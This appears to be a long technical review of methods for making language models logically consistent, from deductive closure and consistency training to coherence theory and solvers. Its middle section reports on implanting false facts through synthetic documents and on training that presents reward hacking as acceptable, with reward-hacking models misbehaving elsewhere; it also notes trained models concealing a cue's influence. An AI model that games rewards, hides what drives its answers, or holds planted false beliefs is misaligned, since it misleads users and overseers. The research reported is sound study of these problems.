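Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to the statement that Sydney is the capital of Australia, 20% to its implication that the capital is on the coast, and 70% to the contradictory statement that the capital is Canberra. If the Sydney statement is true, the coast statement must be true and the Canberra statement false. Multiplying the probabilities of these three judgments gives a score of 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.036. If the Sydney statement is false, the highest-scoring option is to reject the coast statement and accept the Canberra statement, which gives 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.224. The method therefore rejects the Sydney statement, even though the model gave it a 60% probability.

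Deductive closure training compares statements only when choosing the training data. It then fine-tunes the model on each statement separately, but this can still make the model more consistent. On 250 pairs of similar statements, with only one true statement in each pair, Llama 2 7B originally labelled both statements true in 34.4% of pairs. After deductive closure training on its own statements, with no outside facts, it did so in 19.2%.

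The researchers update a model by treating the new facts as true and training the model on their consequences. They tested this on MQuAKE, a set of questions whose answers follow from a changed fact after several steps of reasoning. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Method | 10 new facts | 1,000 new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the new facts alone | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| MEMIT, which edits selected weights | 11.1% | 0.6% |
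| MeLLo, which looks up new facts in a separate memory | 15.3% | 11.4% |
| Deductive closure training on direct implications | 20.0% | 8.1% |
| The same, on implications drawn with the help of related facts | 41.7% | 12.3% |
| The same, on both kinds of implication | 30.0% | 15.4% |

Fine-tuning on the new facts alone barely affected answers to questions that depended on them. Training on the facts' consequences helped, but most answers were still wrong, and the best result was much lower with 1,000 facts than with 10. The method also raised accuracy on reversed questions about celebrities' parents from 2.2% to 48.3%, although its general instructions included no specific request for reversals. The experiments covered only one layer of implications, so they do not show how much repeating the process would help.

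### Facts implanted through many documents

A larger and more varied set of training texts can produce much broader changes. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic document fine-tuning to implant false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, the model was fine-tuned on 40,000 generated documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. The documents included news articles, textbooks and academic papers, all written as if the fact were true.

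The researchers then tested the model on tasks that depend on the fact without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The model's answers usually fitted the false fact unless it was obviously wrong. Stating the fact in a persuasive prompt had a similar effect, but editing selected weights did not. Training on diverse documents worked better than training on paraphrases of a single description.

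The model may have already seen some of these consequences in its training documents. The researchers generated those documents from a detailed description of a world in which the fact is true, and the description included some of the fact's implications. The results show that a model can apply an implanted fact to very different tasks, but not how many of the consequences it worked out for itself.

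When challenged, models trained on the documents also kept to the false fact more consistently than models that had only read it in a prompt. They usually kept to it even when another model argued against it or the prompt warned that they had learned something false. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on such documents to accept whatever facts appear in a marked section of its prompt. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model dropped the facts more easily when challenged than models trained on documents about the specific fact.

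The model's answers remained inconsistent across prompts when it was trained on claims that contradict basic knowledge. After training on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used this law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to find errors in a text. Ordinary training had taught the model the correct law in many contexts, and the new documents replaced that law in only some of them.

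Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar limit with attitudes. They trained models on synthetic documents that presented reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a task to earn reward, as acceptable. The models then described reward hacking favourably, but when reinforcement learning later taught them to do it, they still began to misbehave in unrelated situations, as models often do after such training. Stating in the prompt during reinforcement learning that reward hacking was acceptable prevented this wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny conclude that training on synthetic documents can create new associations predictably but does not easily override old ones.

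The method can also make a model less consistent in other ways. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) cites studies in which the method damaged models' capabilities and made their preferences less coherent.

### Which consequences must appear in training?

A model can often handle a rewording it never saw in training if the rewording keeps the fact's original order and the training data states the fact in several ways, as it did in the GPT-3 experiment.

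A model can also get some reversals right without being trained on them directly, if other facts support them. Lampinen and colleagues built a set of 110 linked categories, modelled on real ones but with invented names. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, probably because other facts supported the same answer. For example, a model that has learned that birds include eagles may conclude that eagles are birds partly because it has also read that eagles have wings. When the training data contained only one fact about a category, the category's other properties remained hard to infer, even with the facts in the prompt.

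A model that answers immediately has difficulty combining two facts it learned separately. Zhu and colleagues proved that, in their simplified transformer, learning "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" separately does not make the model predict C directly from A. If the model writes down B first, it can use one learned fact to get from A to B and the other to get from B to C.

*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Gemini 2.5 Flash to recall relevant facts from fine-tuning and reason from them. The training rewarded correct answers reached this way. The skill carried over to a separate set of facts that the model had learned only through fine-tuning, whereas data augmentation gave no improvement on facts it had not covered. For conclusions that the model can reach this way, training can therefore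 teach a general method of recall and reasoning instead of listing every consequence.

Reasoning helped much less with strict reversals, where no other fact leads to the answer. A model asked who directed a film can recall what a particular person directed, but it first has to generate the right name. Gemini learned to propose names and check each one by recalling facts about that person. This worked better than chance but much worse than putting the facts in the prompt, partly because the checks were unreliable.

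Strict reversals therefore still depend on suitable training data. The most dependable solution is to train on the reversed fact or to make the model fill in the missing name. Ma and colleagues found that the exact reversed fact is not always necessary, but they still had to train their model to give Alice's name as the answer to a question about a wife.

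## Can models be trained directly to be consistent?

Developers can train a model to be consistent by comparing its answers to related prompts during training. This has greatly reduced contradictions on prompts like those used in training, but the reduction is usually smaller on other kinds of prompts. The method works only when combined with another objective, such as accuracy, because a model can be consistently wrong. Training that scores each forecast separately against the real outcome has also made forecasts more coherent.

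### Scoring groups of answers

Pres and colleagues start from the score φ, which is 0 for a consistent group of answers and −1 for a violation. They propose to maximise

L(θ) + λ E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and L(θ) is an ordinary objective that scores each prompt alone. The second part, a cross-input term, is the average score when the model answers every prompt in the group separately, and λ sets how much consistency counts. Reinforcement learning can optimise the cross-input term by giving all the answers in a group the same reward.

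The paper also gives two variants. A hard constraint allows only parameters for which E[φ] = 0, meaning that the model never contradicts itself on these groups. Gradient descent can't easily enforce this, so in practice developers discard inconsistent answers when the model generates them. The other variant is a projection. It finds the consistent distribution q that is closest to the model's distribution p, and moves the model towards it by maximising

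L(θ) − min over q of KL(q ‖ p)

Pres and colleagues print a plus sign before the distance, but the distance must be subtracted to bring the model closer to q. In the simplest version, developers have the model answer groups of prompts, filter for the groups with consistent answers, and fine-tune the model on those. Deductive closure training, which fine-tunes a model on the most probable consistent set of its own judgments, is roughly one round of this process.

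The weighted version can change more than consistency. Suppose a model says yes to a claim with probability a and to its negation with probability b. Two sampled answers conflict if both are yes or both are no, so

E[φ] = −(ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If a is 70% and b is 30%, the probabilities are coherent, but the score is −0.42 because sampled answers conflict in 42% of trials. The score reaches 0 only when the model is certain the claim is true or certain it is false. Training on this term alone would therefore move a model from 70% to 100%, and a model that started at 30% to 0%, whether or not the claim is true. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) describes a reward with the same tendency, because it is highest when all sampled answers to a question agree. The paper extends this reward to agreement across languages.

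When two answers conflict, a consistency score doesn't determine which one should change. *Self-CTRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make a model's description of its behaviour match what it does. If the model's stated rule implies that it will refuse a request but it complies, training can make it refuse or make it state a looser rule.

Pres and colleagues answer several objections, including that someone still has to specify which prompts are related and how their answers should relate. They reply that checking whether two answers agree is easier than writing a good answer, and that models can both do the checking and generate related prompts. This reply is convincing for negations and translations, but less so for users' remarks, which may or may not be relevant.

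Another objection is that a model may become consistent in a trivial way, such as by answering so cautiously that it never contradicts itself. Pres and colleagues would therefore combine consistency training with rewards for helpful and specific answers, or apply it last with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In the example above, a drift penalty would limit how far the model moves towards certainty, but that move still wouldn't depend on the truth.

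Consistency training might also make a model too rigid where context should matter, which Pres and colleagues treat as an open question. They argue that in high-stakes work, a model that could reliably explain its own behaviour would be worth some loss of accuracy.

### Learning to ignore a remark

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to ignore hints about the answer to a multiple-choice question. Their method has three steps:

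1. The model answers the plain question, and the researchers save its reply.
2. They add a remark that suggests a randomly chosen answer, such as "I think it's B".
3. They fine-tune the model to give the saved reply to the question with the remark.

The method doesn't require correct answers, so if the saved reply is wrong, the model learns to repeat the mistake. Its loss is the ordinary −log p(y | x′), where x′ is the prompt with the remark and y is the model's own answer to a different prompt. No term in the loss involves both prompts, so they are linked only through the data.

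Chua and colleagues measured how much more often a model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt favoured it. They instead counted changed answers in the tests that asked "Are you sure?" or reordered the options. They fine-tuned the control model on its own replies to plain questions.

| Bias | Original model | Control | Bias-augmented training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
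| "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of all eight biases not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The method nearly eliminated the bias it was trained on and reduced the others by 37% on average. It did not reduce bias from the order of options, perhaps because that bias involves no added text for the model to ignore. When the training data used only one wording of the suggestion instead of many paraphrases, the other biases fell by only 20% on average.

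Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, work on the model's activations instead of its replies. They first tested this without training, by running Gemma 2 2B on a plain question, saving its activations, and copying them into a run on the same question with a misleading remark added. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying the activations of a single layer raised the rate only to 65%.

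Activation consistency training teaches a model to produce such activations itself. Its loss is the average, over layers l and token positions t, of

‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖²

where h(x′) is the trained model's activation vector for the prompt with the remark and h₀(x) is the original model's vector for the plain prompt. In "I'd love it to be the Amazon. Is the Nile longer than the Amazon?", the loss would compare only the tokens of the question, which end both prompts. Comparing more positions made training unstable.

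The table shows how often five models avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested.

| Model | Original | Bias-augmented training | Activation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Accuracy on plain questions changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model, improved the least, and its gain from activation training was within the margin of error. Using the model's own replies as targets was important. When Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini on replies from the older GPT-3.5-Turbo, its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

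The two methods gave similar results but changed Gemma 3 4B in different ways. Bias-augmented training moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, and activation training barely reduced the loss on the saved replies. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tests matching other internal quantities. Across five models, matching attention patterns left about 2% of the original bias on one held-out test, but activation training did best on another.

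### Matching rates instead of whole replies

Both methods train a model to behave as though the remark were absent, which can make it less likely to mention the remark. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that after bias-augmented training, models mentioned a biasing cue less often even when it had changed their answer. A user reading the reasoning would then be less likely to notice the cue's influence.

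Their alternative is to match only how often the model gives the suggested answer. The model answers the plain and the biased prompt 128 times each. If p is the rate of the suggested answer with the cue and p₀ is the rate without it, each reply to the biased prompt receives the reward

−(p − p₀)(T − p)

where T is 1 if the reply gives the suggested answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose p is 40% and p₀ is 5%. A reply with the suggested answer gets −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other reply gets +0.14. Training therefore lowers p, and the reward disappears when the two rates are equal. Unlike the bias-augmented loss, this reward is a cross-input term, because it depends on samples from both prompts.

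Imran and colleagues used both methods to train models on one bias and tested them on five others. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two methods reduced the other biases by about the same amount on average. For GPT-OSS-20B, only rate matching reduced them on average. Rate matching also preserved mentions of the cue on the untrained biases. It used 64 questions, compared with 2,048 for bias-augmented training, but needed far more computation per question.

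### Hints that are right

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models on the same data with four methods: bias-augmented training, activation training, attention matching and rate matching. All four made the models follow wrong suggestions less often. But on questions the models got wrong without help, correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The difference between the two drops ranged from −2 to +7 percentage points.

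This follows from the objective, since a model that ignores every suggestion is perfectly invariant. Whether that is a defect depends on how often users' suggestions are right. In the training data, only 239 of 1,213 suggestions were correct, so ignoring them was sensible. A doctor's suggestion about a diagnosis is more likely to be right, and a model that ignored it would lose useful evidence. Gupta and colleagues tried using the correct answers to choose the training targets, but this mostly weakened resistance to wrong suggestions as well. They cite another study that rewarded correct answers and made suggestions right half the time. Its models still performed well when the suggestion was right.

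The improvement also depended on where the suggestion appeared in the prompt. During training, it always came before the question. When it came at the end of the prompt, activation training and attention matching removed less than a tenth of the tendency to follow wrong suggestions. Bias-augmented training with suggestions in four positions also reduced this tendency when the suggestion came at the end, but for Llama it halved the improvement when the suggestion came at the start.

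Some of the apparent resistance to suggestions was empty consistency. After rate matching, Gemma answered D to 54% of plain questions, and a model that favours D will often give that answer even when the prompt suggests A, B or C. On the trained cue, fine-tuning Gemma on its own answers to plain questions had two-thirds of the effect of bias-augmented training, but the same control made Llama follow suggestions more.

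All these methods take the model's behaviour on plain prompts as the standard, so they can reinforce faults the model already has. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) found that consistency training increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it in models fine-tuned to be sycophantic.

### Betting against the model

Dragonevskiy trained models on probabilities instead of sampled answers. An adversary, called the trader, makes the most profitable bet against the model's probabilities for two linked claims, and the training loss includes the guaranteed profit:

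loss = task loss + λ × profit + μ(p − t)²

The task loss rewards correct yes-or-no answers about known facts. The last term is an accuracy anchor, where p is the probability the model gives a claim and t is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The trader can bet on a claim and its negation, or on one claim in the Russian and English formats from Dragonevskiy's earlier measurements. The profits are

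|p(claim) + p(negation) − 1| / 2 and |p(format 1) − p(format 2)| / 2

This penalty is zero for any coherent probabilities, unlike a reward for matching samples. It is zero for a model that gives a claim 70% and its negation 30%, but also for a model that always answers 50%.

The first experiment, with Qwen2.5-1.5B, left out the anchor. On new claims, the median negation profit was 0.003 with the trader and 0.331 in control runs with the task loss alone. But two of the four runs with the trader collapsed, and their accuracy on questions that required chaining comparisons fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found that a collapsed model either gave every claim a probability of about 50% or gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with one another but no longer tracked whether the claims were true.

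The second experiment added the anchor and reduced λ from 1 to 0.3. Claims about invented things had no anchor, since 50% is a reasonable answer when nothing is known. The table gives averages over ten runs for each kind of training.

| Measure on new items | Before training | Control | Trader and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median negation profit | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Mean cross-format profit | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
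| Mean transitivity profit (not trained) | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on chained comparisons | 73.0% | 94.0% | 91.4% |

The profit on each pair is half the underlying error. In the control, the probabilities of a typical claim and its negation added up to a total about 56 percentage points away from 100%. With the trader and anchor, the total was off by 0.3 points. The average cross-format gap fell from about 23 points to 8. Eight of the ten runs met the stability criteria, and one of the other two narrowly missed them.

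A later ablation removed the trader but kept the anchor. The median negation profit was 0.118, so the anchor alone accounts for part of the improvement on negations. This makes sense because the anchor gives a true claim a target of 1 and its negation a target of 0. But the cross-format profit was no better than in the control, so the cross-format improvement came from the trader.

The transitivity test used groups of three claims linked by a rule, such as that if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C. The trader never bet on such groups, and Dragonevskiy's theory had predicted no improvement on them, but coherence on them improved in all ten runs. The original model was already close to coherent on this pattern, so most of the benefit came from preventing the damage that ordinary fine-tuning does. In the first experiment, claims joined by "and" showed no improvement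 beyond noise.

The results carried over only partly to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The median negation profit fell from 0.118 to 0.000, and the cross-format profit fell from 0.059 to 0.030. However, one of four runs collapsed to 51.3% accuracy on facts, and another narrowly missed the stability criterion. Four more runs, with either a smaller λ or a larger μ, did not collapse. This suggests λ and μ need retuning for each model size, but two runs per setting are too few to be sure.

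Dragonevskiy also tested whether the trader could find profitable bets without being given the logical relations. A small neural network divided its stake among four genuine bets and four decoys that could never guarantee a profit. It learned to put 75% of its stake on the genuine bets. The model trained against this network became about as coherent as the one trained against the exact trader, but its accuracy on chained comparisons was lower, at 73.5%.

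The method also worked on Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. With the trader, the mean cross-format profit was 0.061, compared with 0.125 in the control, and accuracy on facts was higher. When the test used a Russian phrase for negation that was absent from training, the median profit rose from almost zero to 0.0052, still far below the control's 0.126.

### Training forecasters on outcomes

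Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, improved coherence without scoring any forecasts together. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting website. For a news question, such as who will become prime minister of Ukraine, the model gives an answer and a probability q that it is right. One part of the reward is

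1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong

If the answer is right with probability r and the model states probability q, the expected reward is 2rq − q². This is highest when q = r, so the rule is proper. When r is 30%, stating 30% gives an expected reward of 0.09, while stating 90% gives −0.27.

This reward alone led to another empty solution. The model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples, because a correct guess at low confidence earned little reward. Adding a reward of 1 for a correct answer reduced that share to about 4%.

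Chandak and colleagues then applied the consistency checks of Paleka and colleagues to forecasts about events up to 2028. The model improved by 44% on the betting measure and by 19% on the measure based on statistical noise. This fits the theorem of Predd and colleagues, which applies more directly here than in pretraining because the reward scores each written percentage against the outcome.

Better calibration may explain part of the gain. The betting measure heavily weights contradictions between near-certain forecasts, so a model can improve on it by becoming less overconfident. *Future-as-Label* (2026) also reports better accuracy and calibration from training on real outcomes with proper scoring rules.

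Dragonevskiy's control runs also trained the model by scoring one answer at a time, but it became less coherent on negations, formats and transitivity. These runs were much shorter than Chandak and colleagues' training, used a smaller model, and covered a narrow set of facts with known answers rather than varied questions whose outcomes were uncertain beforehand. Pointwise training can therefore raise or lower coherence, but the experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference matters.

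### How far does the training carry over?

The tests differ greatly in how closely they resemble the training.

| Work | Trained on | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Chua and colleagues | Suggested answers | Suggested answers and eight other biases, on new tasks |
| Irpan and colleagues | Suggested wrong answers | Suggested wrong answers, on new questions |
| Imran and colleagues | Arguments for a wrong answer | The same bias and five others, on harder questions |
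| Gupta and colleagues | Suggested answers before the question | Suggestions in other positions, correct suggestions and five other kinds of cue |
| Dragonevskiy | Negations and two formats, with claims built from templates | New claims from the same templates, a new negation phrase and two untrained logical patterns |
| Chandak and colleagues | Single questions about news events | Groups of related forecasts about later events |

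Irpan and colleagues' sycophancy test changes only the questions, so it can't show whether a model would resist a different kind of pressure. Chua and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both tested other kinds and found smaller improvements than on the trained cue. All four studies of biasing cues used multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter and agreement is easy to check. Dragonevskiy's tests cover more logical relations but not free text.

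The training method may matter as well as the data. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) trained models to give a verdict on a whole set of rules that matches their verdicts on the individual rules. In preliminary experiments, fine-tuning on consistent examples carried over poorly to new scenarios, so the researchers turned to reinforcement learning. Rate matching, which also uses reinforcement learning, carried over best to new kinds of cue in Gupta and colleagues' comparison, although much of its lead on Gemma is due to Gemma's bias toward the letter D.

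## Can any method guarantee full consistency?

A system can guarantee consistent answers by deriving them all from one fixed description of the world, but that description may be wrong. Making a model's existing, partly contradictory answers consistent without losing accuracy is much harder. Practical methods either guarantee consistency within a limited group of related prompts or only make contradictions less common.

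### Why coherence is hard to check

Andrews and Sarkar's linear program needs a list of every possible outcome. For one stock's next-day return, the list has four ranges. But 300 unrelated yes-or-no facts can combine in 2³⁰⁰ ways, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no computer could write out the list.

A cleverer method might avoid the list, but probably not in every case. Logicians call deciding whether a set of stated probabilities is coherent "probabilistic satisfiability", and *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) traces the problem back to George Boole. It is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes, where "quickly" means in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, since a fast method for any one of them would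 give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

*Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) outlines the proof. Call an assignment of true or false to every basic fact a scenario. If the probabilities of n claims are coherent, a mixture of at most n + 1 scenarios can produce them. A computer can quickly check such a mixture, so the problem is in NP.

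The other half of the proof is a reduction from satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether any scenario meets every condition on a list. The reduction assigns each condition a probability of 100%. A distribution can produce these probabilities only if every scenario with nonzero probability meets all the conditions, so they are coherent if and only if such a scenario exists. A fast test of coherence would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly.

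Take four conditions about who attends a meeting:

- Ines or Jonas attends, or both do.
- Ines attends or Jonas stays away.
- Ines stays away or Jonas attends.
- At least one of them stays away.

Each condition rules out exactly one of the four possible combinations, so any three can hold together but all four cannot. Assigning all four a probability of 100% is therefore incoherent. This is easy to see with two people, but it may be hard to see with hundreds of people and conditions.

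Checking consistency can be harder with probabilities than with ordinary logic. *On the Complexity of the Numerically Definite Syllogistic and Related Fragments* notes that checking coherence remains NP-hard when each condition mentions at most two basic facts, although ordinary satisfiability is easy in that case. Suppose someone will colour a map in red, green and blue. A forecaster gives each country a one-third chance of each colour, and is certain that no country gets two colours and no neighbours share one. Without the one-third chances, leaving every country uncoloured would meet all the conditions. But each country's chances add up to 100%, so every country must have a colour in every scenario. The forecasts are therefore coherent if and only if three colours are enough for the map, and deciding whether they are enough is NP-complete.

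### A ladder of weaker standards

Since full coherence is hard to check, Dragonevskiy proposes a series of weaker standards. At level k, a trader may bet on at most k claims at a time, all linked by a rule of inference. Level 2 covers a claim and its negation, or two wordings of one claim. Level 3 adds rules with two premises, such as transitivity. The trader's guaranteed profit never falls as k increases, and when k equals the total number of claims, the standard is full coherence.

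For a fixed k, the number of groups grows only as a power of the number of claims, but a thousand claims still contain about 500,000 pairs, 166 million triples and 8 trillion groups of five. Each check is fast only if the rule shows directly which combinations of answers are possible. A single long claim can contain a whole satisfiability problem, and giving that claim a positive probability is incoherent if the problem has no solution.

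Passing one level does not guarantee passing the next. The four conditions about the meeting, each at 100%, pass every check on three claims, but a trader who bets against all four with a stake of 0.25 each collects 1 and always pays out 0.75, for a profit of 0.25. The same construction with ten people produces 1,024 conditions, any 1,023 of which can hold together, and the profit falls to 1/1,024. A contradiction that appears only at a high level can therefore be very small.

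### Must a limited system contradict itself?

Dragonevskiy concludes from NP-completeness that any agent with bounded computing power, human or machine, can be coherent only up to some level of the ladder. This does not follow, because the result is about checking probabilities that come from elsewhere, and a system that produces its own can choose ones that are certain to be coherent. Similarly, multiplying two large primes is easy even though recovering them from the product appears to be hard.

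Suppose a system stores "true" or "false" for every basic fact in its vocabulary. It answers a question by looking up the facts involved and applying "and", "or" and "not", which takes time proportional to the length of the question. Its answers are all true in the same stored scenario, so they cannot contradict one another. Such a system is fast and fully consistent, but it may be wrong about almost everything, like a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

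The system can also be coherent without being certain. It could store 100 scenarios and report the share in which a claim is true. These shares obey every law of probability as long as the system uses the same scenarios for every question. If it simulated 100 new ones each time, its answers would vary by chance and no longer be exactly coherent.

Computational hardness matters when the system's answers must also fit what it already knows. Finding a scenario that fits a list of facts and rules supplied from outside is the satisfiability problem again. Making forecasts coherent with the smallest changes is at least as hard as checking whether they are coherent, because the smallest change is zero exactly when they already are. A developer could do this work in advance so that the system could answer quickly, but the system might need a new scenario each time a fact changed.

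NP-completeness describes the worst case, and modern solvers handle many large problems quickly. It does not explain the contradictions researchers usually find in language models. Most of these involve two to four claims, such as a claim and its negation, and a computer can check a group that small almost instantly.

### Questions that no program can settle

A stored scenario works only if a finite list of facts settles every question, but some questions, such as whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, cover infinitely many cases. In the 1930s, Kurt Gödel and J. Barkley Rosser showed that if a program can list a set of axioms, and those axioms are consistent and strong enough for basic arithmetic, they leave some arithmetical questions unsettled. So no program can accept the usual axioms, answer every arithmetical question and stay consistent. Nor can a program compute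 coherent probabilities for all arithmetical claims if it gives the axioms 100%, because another program could use those probabilities to build a complete and consistent set of answers, which the theorem rules out.

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) set a standard that a program can meet. Their algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and revises them as a theorem prover confirms more results. The standard again involves traders, and it requires that no trader whose strategy can be computed efficiently can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

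They proved that under this standard, the probability of each claim settles towards a limit and the limits are coherent. If a fast program can generate a series of theorems, the algorithm also eventually learns to give each new one a high probability as soon as it appears, even if proving it would take far longer.

These guarantees do not ensure that the probabilities are coherent on any particular day. A trader can still make some profit, and the theorem gives no useful deadline for correcting a given contradiction. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use. It shows that a program can keep moving towards coherence on questions where perfect coherence is impossible, but it does not guarantee that two answers given today will agree.

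### Separate answers from one hidden solution

Computer scientists have studied when answers computed separately can all fit one solution. *Fast Local Computation Algorithms* (Rubinfeld et al., 2011) presents methods that answer questions about parts of a huge solution without computing the whole. These methods need no record of earlier answers because every query uses the same random seed, a number that determines all the random choices.

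Suppose an organisation wants a committee that has no two rivals on it and that nobody else could join without facing a rival. The seed gives everyone a random number, and each person joins unless a rival with a lower number does. Lena has 0.2, Marco 0.5 and Nadia 0.7, and Marco is a rival of both women. To decide whether Nadia joins, the algorithm must first decide about Marco, which depends on Lena. Lena has no rival with a lower number, so she joins. Marco is therefore left out, and Nadia joins. A separate query about Marco uses the same numbers, so it also leaves him out. If each query used new numbers, one might admit Marco and another Nadia, even though they are rivals.

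The search is usually short if nobody has many rivals. Rubinfeld and colleagues also gave a method for satisfiability problems in which each condition shares facts with only a few others. No fast method of this kind can work for every satisfiability problem unless all NP-complete problems can be solved quickly.

A language model's parameters are also the same for every query, so answering prompts separately does not by itself make contradictions inevitable. However, the committee algorithm has exact information about who is a rival of whom, whereas a language model would have to identify which other claims bear on a question and settle them the same way each time.

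### Sharing the sampling noise

A simple version of this idea reduces the contradictions that come from random sampling. de Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025), in *Waste Not, Want Not*, start from a standard way of choosing a token at random. The software adds a random number from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. Each token then comes up exactly as often as its probability requires. Their method reuses the same random numbers for different prompts. If an option k has probability pₖ after one prompt and qₖ after another, the chance that both choices are k is

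P(both k) = pₖqₖ / (pₖqₖ + Σ max(pᵢqₖ, qᵢpₖ))

where the sum runs over the other options. Suppose a model says yes to one wording with a probability of 60% and to another with 40%. The formula gives 0.24/(0.24 + 0.36) = 40% for two yeses and the same for two noes, so the answers conflict in 20% of trials instead of 52%. For yes-or-no answers, the rate of conflict equals the gap between the two probabilities, and no method that preserves both probabilities can do better.

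Sampling with shared noise can make a model's answers to a claim and its negation less consistent. If a model gives the claim a probability of 60% and the negation 40%, its probabilities are coherent, and consistent answers would be yes to one and no to the other. With shared noise, the model gives the same answer to both questions in 80% of trials, compared with 48% for independent sampling. Swapping the random numbers for yes and no in one of the questions would prevent these contradictions, but the software would first have to recognise the negation.

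In longer replies, the same word may come up at different positions, so de Mijolla and colleagues devised a way to reuse the random numbers without changing the probability of any reply. They also tried averaging the model's next-token predictions over several rewordings of a prompt. They tested both methods on 300 instructions and their rewordings, with four models from the Llama and Mistral families. Together, the methods raised the measured similarity of replies by more than 10% in some cases. Sharing random numbers adds almost no computation, while averaging requires running the model on every rewording and changes the probabilities of replies. Replies were most similar at temperature zero, where the model uses no random numbers to choose words.

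### Stored beliefs and logic solvers

Other methods use a logic solver to correct a model's answers. BeliefBank, which Kassner and colleagues introduced in 2021, stores a model's answers in an external memory. A solver changes some of them to reduce conflicts, and the system adds relevant stored answers to later prompts. ConCoRD, the method in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, takes several possible answers to each question in a batch. A second model estimates which answers contradict each other, and a solver picks the best combination.

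The solver handles a weighted MaxSAT problem, in which each answer and each rule has a weight, and the aim is to violate as little total weight as possible. Suppose a model affirms that whales are fish with a weight of 0.6 and that whales produce milk with a weight of 0.9, and a rule that no fish produces milk has a weight of 0.8. Rejecting the first claim violates a weight of 0.6, which is less than rejecting the second or breaking the rule would, so the solver rejects the claim that whales are fish. If the weights of the two claims were swapped, it would instead reject the claim that whales produce milk, and the result would be just as consistent.

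*Language Models with Rationality* (2023) applies a similar solver to a graph of claims and rules that support the possible answers to a question. After changing the model's answers, it discards any rule that still conflicts with them. The remaining graph is guaranteed to be consistent, but the method may achieve this partly by deleting valid rules.

Such a guarantee covers only the claims and rules in the record. To stay consistent as the record grows, a system must check each new answer against everything already there, which can again mean solving a satisfiability problem. In BeliefBank, the model's answers may also fail to reflect stored answers that the system adds to its prompt.

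### Moving forecasts to the nearest coherent ones

Projection replaces a set of forecasts with the closest coherent set. The geometry behind Predd and colleagues' result guarantees that this lowers the total Brier score whatever the outcome. Dragonevskiy shows that the same holds at every level of the ladder, so a developer can correct only small groups of claims and still be sure of a lower total score.

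The guarantee covers the total error across forecasts, so an individual forecast can still get worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Projection changes both forecasts to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and projection makes it wrong. The total squared error still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025, because the second forecast improves enough to outweigh this, but someone who needs only the first forecast doesn't benefit.

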